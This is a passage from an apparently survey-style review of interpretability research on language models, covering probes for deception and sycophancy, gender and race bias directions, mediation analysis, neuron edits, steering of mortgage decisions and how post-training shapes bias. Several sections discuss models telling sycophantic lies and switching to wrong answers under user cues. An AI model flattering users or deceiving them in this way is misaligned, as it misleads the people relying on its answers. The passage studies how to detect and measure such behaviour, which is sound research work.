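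Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the evidence shows only that the two changes occur together. Training that rewards agreement with users could cause both the sycophancy and the change in activations. The effect is also less robust in two sizes of Qwen 2.5, where it appeared only when the researchers constrained the probes' weights more tightly. A score of 0.74 is also weak, so a developer who wants to detect sycophancy would need examples of it even for a base model.

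### Domains left out of training

Joint training shows that one direction can work for many known domains, but the domains may still have nothing in common. Suppose that true and false statements in domain A lie at (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), and those in domain B at (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). The two truth directions are orthogonal, so a probe trained on either domain performs at chance on the other, but the direction (1, 1, 0) separates both perfectly. On a third domain, with true and false statements at (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), a probe using this joint direction performs at chance.

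Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general direction could be a sum of this kind. Steering with that direction slightly weakened a model's preference for correct answers, whereas steering with most domain-specific directions strengthened it. Azizian and colleagues found that adding their seven separately trained probes together worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets.

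A probe has to be tested on a domain absent from its training, and the results of such tests are mixed. Probes trained on single FLEED types transferred to some existing tests of deception but not others. When Liu and colleagues added the target dataset to the training data, their logistic probe's accuracy rose from 71% to 79%, so a good part of what a joint logistic probe learns can be specific to its target datasets. Their probe's accuracy of about 70% on new task types is a better guide to performance on an unfamiliar task than the nearly perfect scores of Ying and colleagues' joint probe. It would be informative to train that joint probe on all but one of its datasets and test it on the one left out, such as sycophancy.

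In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tried to improve transfer by restricting what a probe can learn. They had Llama-3.2-3B answer questions as its default assistant character and as 15 others, eight deceptive (such as a spin doctor) and seven honest (such as a fact checker). They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions along which the characters differed most. They described every test example by its position along those directions and trained probes on the resulting three numbers instead of the full activations. They did the same for sycophancy, with characters such as a flatterer and a sceptic.

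If the persona hypothesis is right, the difference between honest and deceptive speakers should carry over to new situations better than the details of any one dataset. Mahadik and Skapars tested the approach on five datasets of deception and five of sycophancy. For most pairs of different datasets, the three-number probes transferred better than ordinary ones, with the largest gains where ordinary probes had done badly. Some three-number probes were less accurate than ordinary ones on the dataset they were trained on, which is a reasonable trade-off if the aim is to detect unfamiliar kinds of deception. A set of directions built from both groups of characters also improved many transfers between deception and sycophancy.

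The individual results are imprecise because the sycophancy test sets contain only 22 to 40 examples. With 40 examples, half of them positive, a probe that guesses at random would score between about 0.32 and 0.68 in 95% of tests. The two Llama models in the study are also small, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Still, the gains are consistently in the same direction, so the method is worth trying on larger models, where researchers could apply it to the sycophantic lies that the FLEED probes missed.

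## Locating social bias: probes, mediation analysis and neuron tests

Researchers looked for directions linked to gender in language representations several years before they looked for ones linked to truth. The early work used word embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of context. It produced a method for removing information about a social group and, three years later, evidence that the method removed much less than it seemed to.

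### The gender direction in word vectors

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding, trained on Google News articles, that represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers. The difference between two vectors often matches the relationship between the two words. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "queen" from "king", but also as subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

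They measured a word's gender bias by its position along the difference between "he" and "she":

$$\mathrm{bias}(w) = \vec{w} \cdot (\overrightarrow{he} - \overrightarrow{she})$$

Among occupations, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" lay furthest towards "he".

To remove the bias, they computed a gender direction from ten pairs of gendered words and set the component along it to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition, which includes "nurse" but not "queen". They also made each neutral word equally close to both members of pairs such as "he" and "she". Crowdworkers' ratings indicated that the embedding had become less biased, and standard benchmarks indicated that it was still useful.

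Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender bias remained in the edited vectors. They took the 500 most female-biased and 500 most male-biased words in the original embedding and used an algorithm to sort their edited vectors into two clusters, without giving it the bias labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others, where it was 89% accurate on the edited vectors and 98% accurate on the original ones.

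The edit changed one direction out of 300, so most words kept their neighbours. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Some of this clustering may reflect topic. The most male-biased words included "teammates" and "knee surgery", and the most female-biased included "bra" and "breastfeeding", so an algorithm could separate many of them by distinguishing sport from clothing and childcare. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to keep such associations. But Gonen and Goldberg worried that a system that screens CVs could use these words to disadvantage women, even if no single direction represented gender.

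Their result means that every later claim of removal needs a test that the edit doesn't pass by construction, such as a newly trained classifier or a change in the model's decisions. The edited words scored zero on the original bias measure because the edit had set that measure to zero, so the score was not evidence that the gender information was gone. Methods such as iterative projection and LEACE target linear classifiers in general instead of one chosen direction, but a nonlinear classifier might still recover the group. An edit can be useful even if the information is still recoverable. The edit by Karvonen and Marks reduced gaps in hiring decisions, whether or not another classifier could still identify the applicant's race.

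### Causal mediation analysis

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used a method from medical statistics to study which parts of a model produce a biased output, which neither a direction nor a cluster shows. If a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, the drug can affect health both directly and through the aspirin. Mediation analysis separates these two effects. Vig and colleagues treated the input text as the drug and a component of the model as the aspirin.

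They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured the ratio

$$y = \frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})}$$

They then replaced "nurse" with "man" and computed three effects for a chosen component $z$:

$$\text{Total} = \frac{y_{\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1, \qquad \text{Direct} = \frac{y_{\text{man},\,z(\text{nurse})}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1, \qquad \text{Indirect} = \frac{y_{\text{nurse},\,z(\text{man})}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1$$

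For the direct effect, the text contains "man" but the component keeps the value it had for "nurse". For the indirect effect, the text contains "nurse" but the component takes its value from "man". The published results average these effects over many prompts.

In the nurse example, GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.138. With "man", it gave them 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The last two ratios in this table are invented to complete the example.

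| Text | Component's value | Ratio | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | from "nurse" | 0.138 | none (baseline) |
| man | from "man" | 13.1 | total: 94 |
| man | from "nurse" | 6.92 | direct: 49 |
| nurse | from "man" | 1.38 | indirect: 9 |

Here the direct and indirect effects add up to 58, less than the total effect of 94, because the component and the rest of the model reinforce each other. In a purely linear system, the two effects would add up to the total.

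Vig and colleagues studied attention heads with WinoBias sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which can continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". They changed "she" to "he" and measured how much of the effect passed through each head's attention weights. In the small version of GPT-2, changing ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them. The selection procedure picked its first six heads from layers 4 and 5, in the middle of the model. The other 134 heads also had effects, but many of them reduced the overall effect, so their contributions partly cancelled out.

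The effect was also concentrated in a small share of the neurons, which in this study are single coordinates of the vector at the profession word. Changing 4% of them matched the effect of changing them all. Neurons depended on one another much more than heads did. Their separate indirect effects added up to 4, while changing them together gave an effect of 112.

More than half of the selected neurons were in the word embedding or the first layer. This is partly a result of the method, because replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word in the prompt. The total effect also includes ordinary grammar. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" but favored "he" by 13.1 to 1 after "man" would have a total effect of about 12, even with no stereotype about nurses. The test therefore finds neurons that carry information about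 gender, including the gender of "man", and only some of them may contribute to the stereotype.

### Neurons linked to race and ethnicity

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, combined probes with neuron tests in three newer models, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama-3.1, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used statements about minority groups from the toxicity dataset ToxiGen and sentences from hospital notes. Some notes named the patient's race, while others gave only indirect cues, such as a need for a Spanish interpreter.

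A probe with one direction per group, trained on the final layer's activations averaged over all tokens, identified which of four groups a ToxiGen statement was about with 75% to 78% accuracy. On hospital notes, which covered three groups, accuracy was 90% to 94% when the note stated the patient's race and 76% to 82% when it gave only indirect cues.

Each MLP neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the residual stream. To find neurons that match the probe's directions, Hu and colleagues compared these vectors with the directions by cosine similarity and took the 20 closest in the last four layers. They then multiplied each vector by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, which shows the words the neuron promotes, and kept neurons whose words clearly matched the group.

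One Llama neuron promoted Chinese surnames such as "Huang" and "Wang". Others promoted country names, and neurons matched to Native Americans promoted words such as "colonial" in all three models. These matches are expected, because the researchers selected neurons by the words they promoted. Measuring how strongly the neurons respond to text about the group is a more independent check. Neurons matched to Latinos responded clearly to text about Latinos in Llama and Qwen, but those matched to Asians and Native Americans were much less selective.

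The intervention used the hospital notes with indirect cues, from which the models had to infer the patient's race. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen mostly made the same mistake (27 cases), while Mistral more often labelled White patients as Black (16 cases). Hu and colleagues took the neurons for the wrongly chosen group and multiplied their positive activations by −5 and their negative ones by 5. This made the activations strongly negative, which reverses the neurons' contribution instead of just switching it off.

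On the misclassified cases, reversing the neurons found from explicit race labels eliminated the original wrong answer in all three models. The new answer was correct in every case for Qwen, about 80% of cases for Llama and 75% for Mistral. Reversing the neurons found from indirect cues worked less well and left some of the original errors in place. Stronger edits did damage, and with a factor of 20, Qwen gave no valid answer in 63% of cases.

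These results show that the neurons can suppress a label, but they are weak evidence that the neurons caused the mistakes. When Llama wrongly answered "Asian", its explicit-label neurons for "Asian" already had negative activations on average, so they were pushing against that answer before the edit. In Qwen, the corresponding neurons were about as active for White patients it labelled correctly (6.04) as for those it labelled Asian (5.85). The edit would also look successful if it stopped the model from ever answering "Asian". Testing it on Asian patients whom the model had labelled correctly would show whether this happened.

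Hu and colleagues conclude that information about race is spread across many units and that editing a few of them cannot fully control biased behaviour. Their task measures mistakes about a patient's group. They did not test whether the same neurons affect diagnoses or treatment recommendations, where bias would do more harm.

### Bi-directional bias attribution

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) selects components by their effect on the output instead of their similarity to a probe. It tests inference in two directions. In the forward direction, the model predicts a group from a description such as "this nurturing person". In the backward direction, it predicts the description from the group.

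The first step is to find descriptions that produce lopsided predictions, measured by entropy. If a model gives two genders probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33, compared with 0.69 for an even split. For Llama-3.1-8B, the adjectives with the lowest entropy for gender included "gentle" and "nurturing".

The next step estimates each neuron's contribution to the imbalance. "Neuron" here means one coordinate of the final vector that the model converts into token scores. The forward score for neuron $j$, whose normal value is $\bar h_j$, is

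$$\bar h_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial h_j}\left[\frac{1}{H\big(p(d \mid \alpha \bar h_j)\big)}\right] d\alpha$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the predicted groups $d$. In practice, the method raises the neuron from zero to its normal value in small steps, measures at each step how sensitive the imbalance is to the neuron, averages these sensitivities and multiplies by the normal value. The backward score replaces $1/H$ with a measure of how much the predicted descriptions differ between groups. Lin and colleagues then fix the highest-scoring neurons at a constant value for all inputs.

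The results for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent, were:

| Test | Ideal | Unedited | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet gender: stereotyped choices | 50 | 77.3 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| BBQ: accuracy, ambiguous context | 100 | 54.5 | 66.5 | 74.5 |
| BBQ: accuracy, clear context | 100 | 91.2 | 88.9 | 89.0 |
| WinoBias: stereotyped minus anti-stereotyped | 0 | 25.3 | 5.1 | 1.0 |

The BBQ result is the most convincing. The backward method raised accuracy on ambiguous questions by 20 points and lowered it by about two points on questions with a clear answer, so the model had not simply switched to answering "unknown". One prompting method in the comparison reached 87.7% on ambiguous questions, but its accuracy on clear ones fell to 73.0%. The edit also reduced stereotyped choices on StereoSet more than fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons did, so general disruption is an unlikely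 explanation.

The near-zero gap on WinoBias is harder to interpret because opposite preferences can cancel out, as they can on StereoSet. A model that always answered "he" would also have a gap of zero if "he" were the stereotyped answer in half of the sentences.

The method edits only the last step before the output, so it doesn't identify the source of the bias. Earlier layers may compute the association, and the selected neurons may just pass it on. This limitation matters little to a developer who wants less biased answers.

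### Do internal measures predict biased outputs?

Intrinsic measures test for bias in a model's representations, while extrinsic measures test for bias when the model performs a task. If intrinsic bias predicted extrinsic bias, developers could check a model once instead of testing every use.

The best-known intrinsic measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For a word $w$ and two sets of words $A$ and $B$, such as male and female terms, it computes

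$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

and compares the result between two groups of words, such as career words and family words.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) increased and decreased the bias in word embeddings, trained systems on them, and compared the embeddings' WEAT scores with gaps in the systems' performance between groups. The tasks were pronoun resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to) and hate-speech detection in English and Spanish. Across hundreds of trained systems, they found no correlation that held in all settings. Pronoun resolution showed a moderate positive correlation with one type of embedding and none with another. In English hate-speech detection, the correlation for one measure was positive when they edited finished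 embeddings and negative when they changed the training text.

A mismatch between the measures explains part of this result. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the task data. The correlation became moderate to high for pronoun resolution but remained weak or absent for hate speech. Even an embedding with a WEAT score of zero had a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a common accuracy score, between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

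In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) replaced association scores with a probe. They trained RoBERTa, an older language model, to predict people's occupations from the Bias in Bios biographies, using either the original training data or data altered to reduce bias. Their extractability measure is higher when a probe can more easily learn a person's gender from the model's activations. The bias measure in this table is the correlation between an occupation's share of women and the gap in how often the model correctly predicts that occupation for the women and men who hold it.

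| Training data | Gender extractability | Bias | Bias after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Equal numbers, by removing examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Equal numbers, by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Removing examples to equalise the genders more than halved the bias, but gender remained almost as easy to extract from the representations. When the researchers retrained only the final classification layer, most of the bias came back. Information left in the representations can therefore produce bias again once a developer adapts the model. Gonen and Goldberg had identified this risk, and the retraining experiment demonstrated it in a working classifier.

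Low extractability did not guarantee low bias, though. Removing names and gendered words gave the lowest extractability in the table, yet bias fell only from 0.76 to 0.70. On another bias measure, however, which compares the true occupations of women and men who receive the same prediction, the improvement from removing examples remained after retraining. In pronoun resolution, Orgad and colleagues found a closer link between extractability and bias.

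*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the correlation tests with the intrinsic and extrinsic measures computed on different datasets, and the correlation disappeared ($r^2 = 0.025$). *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared several intrinsic measures with results on Bias in Bios. Some correlated strongly and CrowS-Pairs less so, but the comparison covered only five models.

The most favorable recent evidence comes from comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama, Mistral and Gemma models in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*. Because fine-tuning can shift all of a model's activations, they described each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 fixed reference sentences. They then measured whether sentences about a social group had moved closer to negative descriptions,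 such as "This person is unreliable", than to positive ones.

This shift correlated with a change in biased or toxic output in 15 of 18 settings, with correlations of up to 0.84 in absolute value. The measure worked poorly for Gemma, especially when the fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights. The test was also favorable because each model's checkpoints ranged from one trained on harmless data to one trained on harmful data, with blends of the two in between. Any internal quantity that changed steadily along that range would have correlated with bias. Models that developers had fine-tuned for unrelated purposes would be a harder test.

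Studies of prompted models also conflict. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used matching measures for both kinds of bias and found that biases from pretraining can carry over to tasks. The surname study by Abdullah X measured associations from answers instead of activations and found almost no correlation between the two kinds of bias (0.065), even across 80 individual combinations of model and surname pair.

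These studies support using an internal measure as a warning sign of bias when it covers the same groups, words and kind of text as the task. They do not justify treating a low score as evidence that a model's decisions are fair.

### Group information and its use

A probe may find group information that the model needs for tasks besides choosing pronouns. If a hospital note records that a patient required a Spanish interpreter, a model should be able to use that fact to arrange one for the next visit, even though a probe could also use it to predict the patient's ethnicity.

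A component test gives more direct evidence of bias than a probe because it links part of the model to an output, but the result applies only to the output that researchers measured. In GPT-2, the important heads for WinoBias were in the middle layers, while the important neurons for the profession prompts were mostly in the first layers. Researchers had already found that one of the heads with the largest effects, in layer 5, helps link pronouns to the nouns they refer to. Disabling it might reduce stereotyping but also make the model worse at understanding ordinary sentences.

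A stricter test would locate components on one task and edit them on another. For example, researchers could reverse the race neurons found in hospital notes while the model recommends treatment for patients who differ only in race, then check whether the gap in recommendations shrinks without making them worse.

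## Comparing outputs with activations: what post-training leaves inside

A model can treat two groups equally either because its activations do not distinguish them or because the distinction does not affect its answer. The outputs look the same in both cases, so researchers measure outputs and activations on the same prompts. Much of this work concerns post-training, which developers use partly to reduce biased answers. Some researchers argue that post-training hides bias without removing it.

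### Equal approval rates for mortgages

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, make this argument with mortgage applications. They borrowed a method from economics, in which researchers send employers identical CVs under different names. They used 1,500 pairs of invented applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and US county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans, from lists of 15 names each. Gemma-3-12B, a post-trained Google model with 48 layers, had to answer "A" to approve or "B" to deny.

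The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed within only 22 pairs, with the White applicant approved in 12 and the Black applicant in 10 (p = 0.83). The margin of error on the gap is about 0.6 percentage points, so this is good evidence of equal treatment on this prompt. The model also approved applicants with high credit scores more often, so it wasn't answering at random.

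Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the activations at the last token, where the model produces its answer. At each layer $\ell$, they subtracted the White applicant's activation from the Black applicant's and averaged over all $N$ pairs:

$$\mu^\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^\ell_{i,\text{Black}} - h^\ell_{i,\text{White}}\big)$$

The length of this vector grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They conclude that the model amplifies information about race, then suppresses it just before answering, as a kind of fail-safe.

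The difference grew roughly in step with the activations themselves, which tend to get longer in later layers. It was about 1% of the size of a typical activation both at layer 24, where its length began to grow, and at layer 46, where its length peaked. The final drop may come from rescaling, which models of this kind apply to the residual stream before they score the next token. The software library used in the study normally returns the last layer's activations after that step.

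### Steering the mortgage decisions

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of $\mu^\ell$ to the activations, one layer at a time. Positive multiples move an activation towards the Black average, and negative multiples move it towards the White average. They used 100 pairs, in which the model had approved 32 White applicants and 31 Black ones.

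Adding 40 times the vector at layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of the 32 approvals of White applicants into denials. Steering in early or late layers had little effect. Moving the activations for approved Black applicants towards the White average changed far fewer decisions, and steering in either direction turned few denials into approvals.

The difference was largest in the late layers, but steering there did not work. Tripathy and Buckmann therefore took the vectors from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24. The layer-46 vector, multiplied by ten, reversed all 32 approvals, and the vectors from layers 44 and 46 reversed more decisions than layer 24's own vector at the same multiplier. They infer that the late layers hold a real signal about race that the model has learned not to use.

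This comparison doesn't control for vector length. The layer-46 vector is much longer than the layer-24 vector, so the same multiplier changes the activations much more. If the layer-24 vector had a length of 120, ten times a vector of length 1,200 would be 100 times the natural difference at layer 24. The residual stream is also a running sum, so the late vectors probably still contain much of the layer-24 vector. Late steering may fail only because the model has already computed its answer by then.

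The other two models also approved the two groups at similar rates, and the differences between the groups' activations also grew across layers, but steering gave different results. In Qwen2.5-14B, it worked mainly on Black applicants and in later layers, the reverse of the asymmetry in Gemma. In Llama-3.1-8B, it produced no reliable reversals. At the layers where steering had an effect, it damaged the model's ability to do the task, and "A" and "B" together received less than half of the probability even though the prompt allowed no other answer.

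Tripathy and Buckmann also looked for the race signal with sparse autoencoders at four layers of Gemma. They ranked the features by how much they differed between Black and White applicants, after accounting for credit score and the other financial details. None of the top features was recognisably connected to race. The signal may be spread over many features, or autoencoders with about 16,000 features may be too coarse to isolate it. A difference of 1% could also be lost in the part of the activation that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

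In separate tests, they found that reworded instructions or very light fine-tuning could make Gemma deny more Black applicants.

### Is this evidence of latent bias?

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model has a latent racial bias despite its fair outputs. Their experiments show that the activations carry information linked to race, and that pushing them far enough along the corresponding direction can reverse decisions. The experiments don't establish whether the model has a suppressed tendency to deny Black applicants.

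The size of the push matters more than the small sample. If all 32 approvals flip, the true flip rate for similar applications is probably above 89%. But the push is forty times the natural difference, which is about 1% of a typical activation. That makes the push about 40% of a typical activation, far more than any change of name produces. In the matched pairs, changing the name shifts the activations by the natural difference at every layer, and approval rates stay almost the same.

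A large multiplier can also make a negligible effect look decisive. Suppose the score for "approve" exceeds the score for "deny" by 2 points for a typical approved applicant, and a Black name lowers this margin by 0.06. Hardly any decisions would change. If the effect grew in proportion to the multiplier, a multiplier of 40 would lower the margin by 2.4 points and turn the typical approval into a denial. The direction would influence the decision, but without the multiplier its effect would be too small to matter to applicants.

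The effect may not grow in proportion, though. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often move activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless if later layers ignore the change, but it can also activate "hidden pathways" that produce the expected output by a route the model doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that researchers who cannot tell these cases apart cannot know whether a successful intervention supports their explanation.

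Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, demonstrate the problem with ordinary language tasks. They gave models prompts with mismatched examples, such as English words paired with the wrong Spanish translations, and added a steering vector that brought back the right answers. The effect is the gain in the model's preference for the right answer, as a percentage of the gain from copying in the activations of a correct prompt at that layer and every later one:

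| | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Length of steering vector, relative to the natural change | 77 times | 26 times |
| Effect at full length | 54% | 82% |
| Effect at the natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The steering vectors worked only when they were far longer than the natural difference between a correct and a mismatched prompt. In Llama, other vectors of the same length did little or made things worse, so the direction mattered. In Qwen, three vectors built in other ways did slightly better than the intended one, and a random vector had an effect of 18%. Shih and colleagues chose settings where steering worked well and studied one layer per model, so their results don't show how common this is. But they do show why steering experiments need to control for vector length.

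They also give an example of stronger evidence, in which they fine-tuned a model to track a changing state, such as a position after a series of moves, and edited one stored bit without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. Because the correct next state depended on the move, the edit could not have worked just by pushing the model towards a fixed answer.

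As a placebo in the mortgage study, Tripathy and Buckmann built difference vectors from pairs of names from the same racial group. These vectors were much shorter than the race vectors, even relative to the size of the activations, and reversed far fewer approvals. This is good evidence that the race vectors reflect something the names in each group share, which could be race or something associated with it, such as class.

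The placebo may have failed because its push was weaker, so an equally strong push in an unrelated direction might still have worked. If the names within a group were paired at random, their differences would mostly cancel in the average, leaving a short vector. Multiplying it by 40 would still give a weaker push than the original vector did, and the draft mentions no adjustment for length. The one-sided result is better evidence against general disruption, because the reversed vector has exactly the same length as the original and changed far fewer Black approvals. The direction of the push therefore seems to matter in Gemma, but this does not establish that the model normally relies on that direction.

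The result in Qwen makes latent bias a less natural explanation, because the same reasoning would imply that Qwen has a hidden bias against White applicants. The two models could have learned opposite biases, but the asymmetry could also depend on incidental features of each model that have little to do with beliefs about borrowers.

It is also unclear whether post-training suppressed anything. The version of Gemma without post-training approved every application regardless of credit risk, so there is no earlier bias to compare with. Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of post-training from properties the model already had.

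A simpler possibility is that the model represents race but doesn't use it for this decision. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports such a case for gender. Probes identified the gender of the name signed at the end of a message with up to 71.7% accuracy, but the name didn't affect the model's replies. In the mortgage task, researchers could compare the race vector with random vectors of equal length and with vectors for other details, such as county. They could also remove the race component and check whether any decisions change.

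### Fine-tuning against gender bias

There is better evidence that training can leave a usable gender association in place. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) had models continue sentences such as "My friend is a nurse" and recorded whether the continuation described a woman, a man or neither. They scored each profession from −1 (always a man) to 1 (always a woman). They then fine-tuned the models on over 12,000 examples meant to reduce gender bias, and Llama-3.1-8B's score for "electrician" moved from −0.90 to −0.17.

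Inside the model, the professions still differed along a gender direction built from word pairs such as "woman" and "man". Their spread along this direction had shrunk but remained larger than along almost all of 200 random directions. The professions with the most female activations were largely those whose members the original model had most often described as women. Internal and external bias matched more closely here than in most earlier studies, probably because Bouchouchi and colleagues measured both on the same sentences.

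They also removed the activations' component along this direction to test whether the model uses it. This test is more conservative than adding 40 times a vector, because it only takes away what is already there. Their polarisation score is 0 if the model treats all professions alike and higher if it links some to women and others to men.

| Llama-3.1-8B, professions | Polarisation | With the gender component removed |
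|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| After fine-tuning, with a prompt asking for 1950s gender roles | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The gender direction clearly contributes to the output. But text that avoids gender altogether also scores 0, so the edit may have removed gendered words rather than stereotypes specifically. The 1950s prompt is also weak evidence of hidden bias, because it is a request for stereotypes, and a model can describe the gender roles of the 1950s without tending to apply them.

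The results for other writing tasks are more worrying. Fine-tuning reduced polarisation in short texts for English learners from 0.28 to 0.08 but did not reduce it in bedtime stories about the same professions. The story prompts contained no request for stereotypes. A test on short sentences would not have detected the polarisation that remained in the stories.

### Race and colour in "Aligned but Blind"

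In the mortgage study, a post-trained model retained information about race. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, argue that post-training can make a model represent race less, and that this increases bias. They compared Llama 3 models before and after post-training, using 9,232 prompts adapted from psychological tests of stereotypes.

An explicit prompt is a question about whether the model agrees with a statement linking black or white to words such as "revolver" and "wallet". An implicit prompt is an instruction to assign "black" and "white" to the words. In the 70-billion-parameter model, post-training reduced the share of biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. On implicit prompts, it raised the share of answers that matched "black" with the weapon, the negative word or the word for guilt from 64.1% to 91.4%, compared with 50% for random matching.

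"Black" and "white" can refer to either race or colour. To find out which meaning the model represented, Sun and colleagues copied the activations for these words into a new prompt that asked whether a placeholder referred to race or colour. They averaged the change in each answer's probability over all layers and computed a race-blind score:

$$r = \Delta P(\text{colour}) - \Delta P(\text{race})$$

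If the copied activation raises the probability of "colour" by 0.10 and lowers that of "race" by 0.09, the score is 0.19. A negative score means the activation shifts probability more towards "race" than "colour". Sun and colleagues also tried prompts that described the words purely as colours and prompts that replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake.

| Implicit prompt | Stereotyped answers, post-trained 70B | Race-blind score, post-trained 8B | Race-blind score, base 8B |
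|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 91.4% | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| The same words, described purely as colours | 93.6% | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Racially associated names | 38.5% | −0.345 | −0.038 |

The post-trained model treated the ambiguous words almost exactly as it treated colours. Sun and colleagues suggest that it therefore did not activate the safeguards that limit racist answers. As evidence, they took activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the post-trained 8B model's implicit prompts. Stereotyped answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, with the largest effect in early layers. Fine-tuning the model to read the words as racial terms reduced the figure to 42.4%. The inserted activations came from a real prompt, whereas the mortgage experiment used a vector multiplied many times over.

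The 91.4% is disputable as a measure of racial bias. If the model reads "black" as a colour, it may match the word with "revolver" because of the colour of guns, and the colour is also associated with words such as "tragic". Sun and colleagues count any association that people could plausibly interpret as racial. That standard is reasonable for judging how an answer might come across, but less useful for predicting how the model would treat a Black person. With names, which clearly refer to people, stereotyped answers fell to 38.5%. Refusals may explain part of that fall, because any answer other than the stereotyped one counts as unbiased.

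The link to safeguards is also uncertain. Sun and colleagues measured the contrast between explicit and implicit bias in the 70B model but studied activations mainly in the 8B model. After post-training, the 8B model still gave biased answers to 61.1% of explicit prompts, so its safeguards against explicit bias were evidently weak. The interventions show that strengthening the model's representation of race changes its answers, but Sun and colleagues did not identify a safeguard inside the model or show that one had switched on.

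### Do the two accounts conflict?

The findings are compatible because the mortgage applications used names. In the names condition of Sun and colleagues, post-training made the activations point more strongly towards race, and the larger model gave stereotyped answers less than half the time. Similarly, Tripathy and Buckmann found that Gemma's activations carried information about race but its decisions were even across races. Sun and colleagues found race-blindness only for ambiguous words, which the mortgage study did not test.

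The papers disagree about what to do with the information about race that remains inside a model. Tripathy and Buckmann treat it as a vulnerability that auditors should look for, but leave open whether developers should remove it. Sun and colleagues think a model needs to represent race to avoid racist answers, in which case removing that representation could make bias worse. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, however, neutralising race directions reduced the gaps. Removing the information could be right for some tasks and keeping it right for others. A model can assess a loan application without information about the applicant's race, but it may need to represent racial meanings to detect an offensive word association.

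### Sycophancy before and after post-training

For sycophancy, the evidence suggests that post-training can create much of the problem. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, studied seven cues that draw a model towards a wrong answer. "Bias" here means following an irrelevant cue and has nothing to do with social groups. The cues were:

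- a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is C"
- an irrelevant argument for a wrong answer
- a true but irrelevant fact that points to a wrong answer
- worked examples with wrong answers
- worked examples in which the word "squares" goes with a particular letter
- worked examples that judge decisions by their outcomes
- a fabricated earlier reply in which the model has already chosen the wrong answer

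Gupta and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to base and post-trained versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with and without each cue. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly without the cue. A case counts as flipped if the model switched to the wrong option that the cue favored, and as resisted if it kept the right answer. The percentages below are the number of flipped cases divided by the total of flipped and resisted cases, calculated from the published counts.

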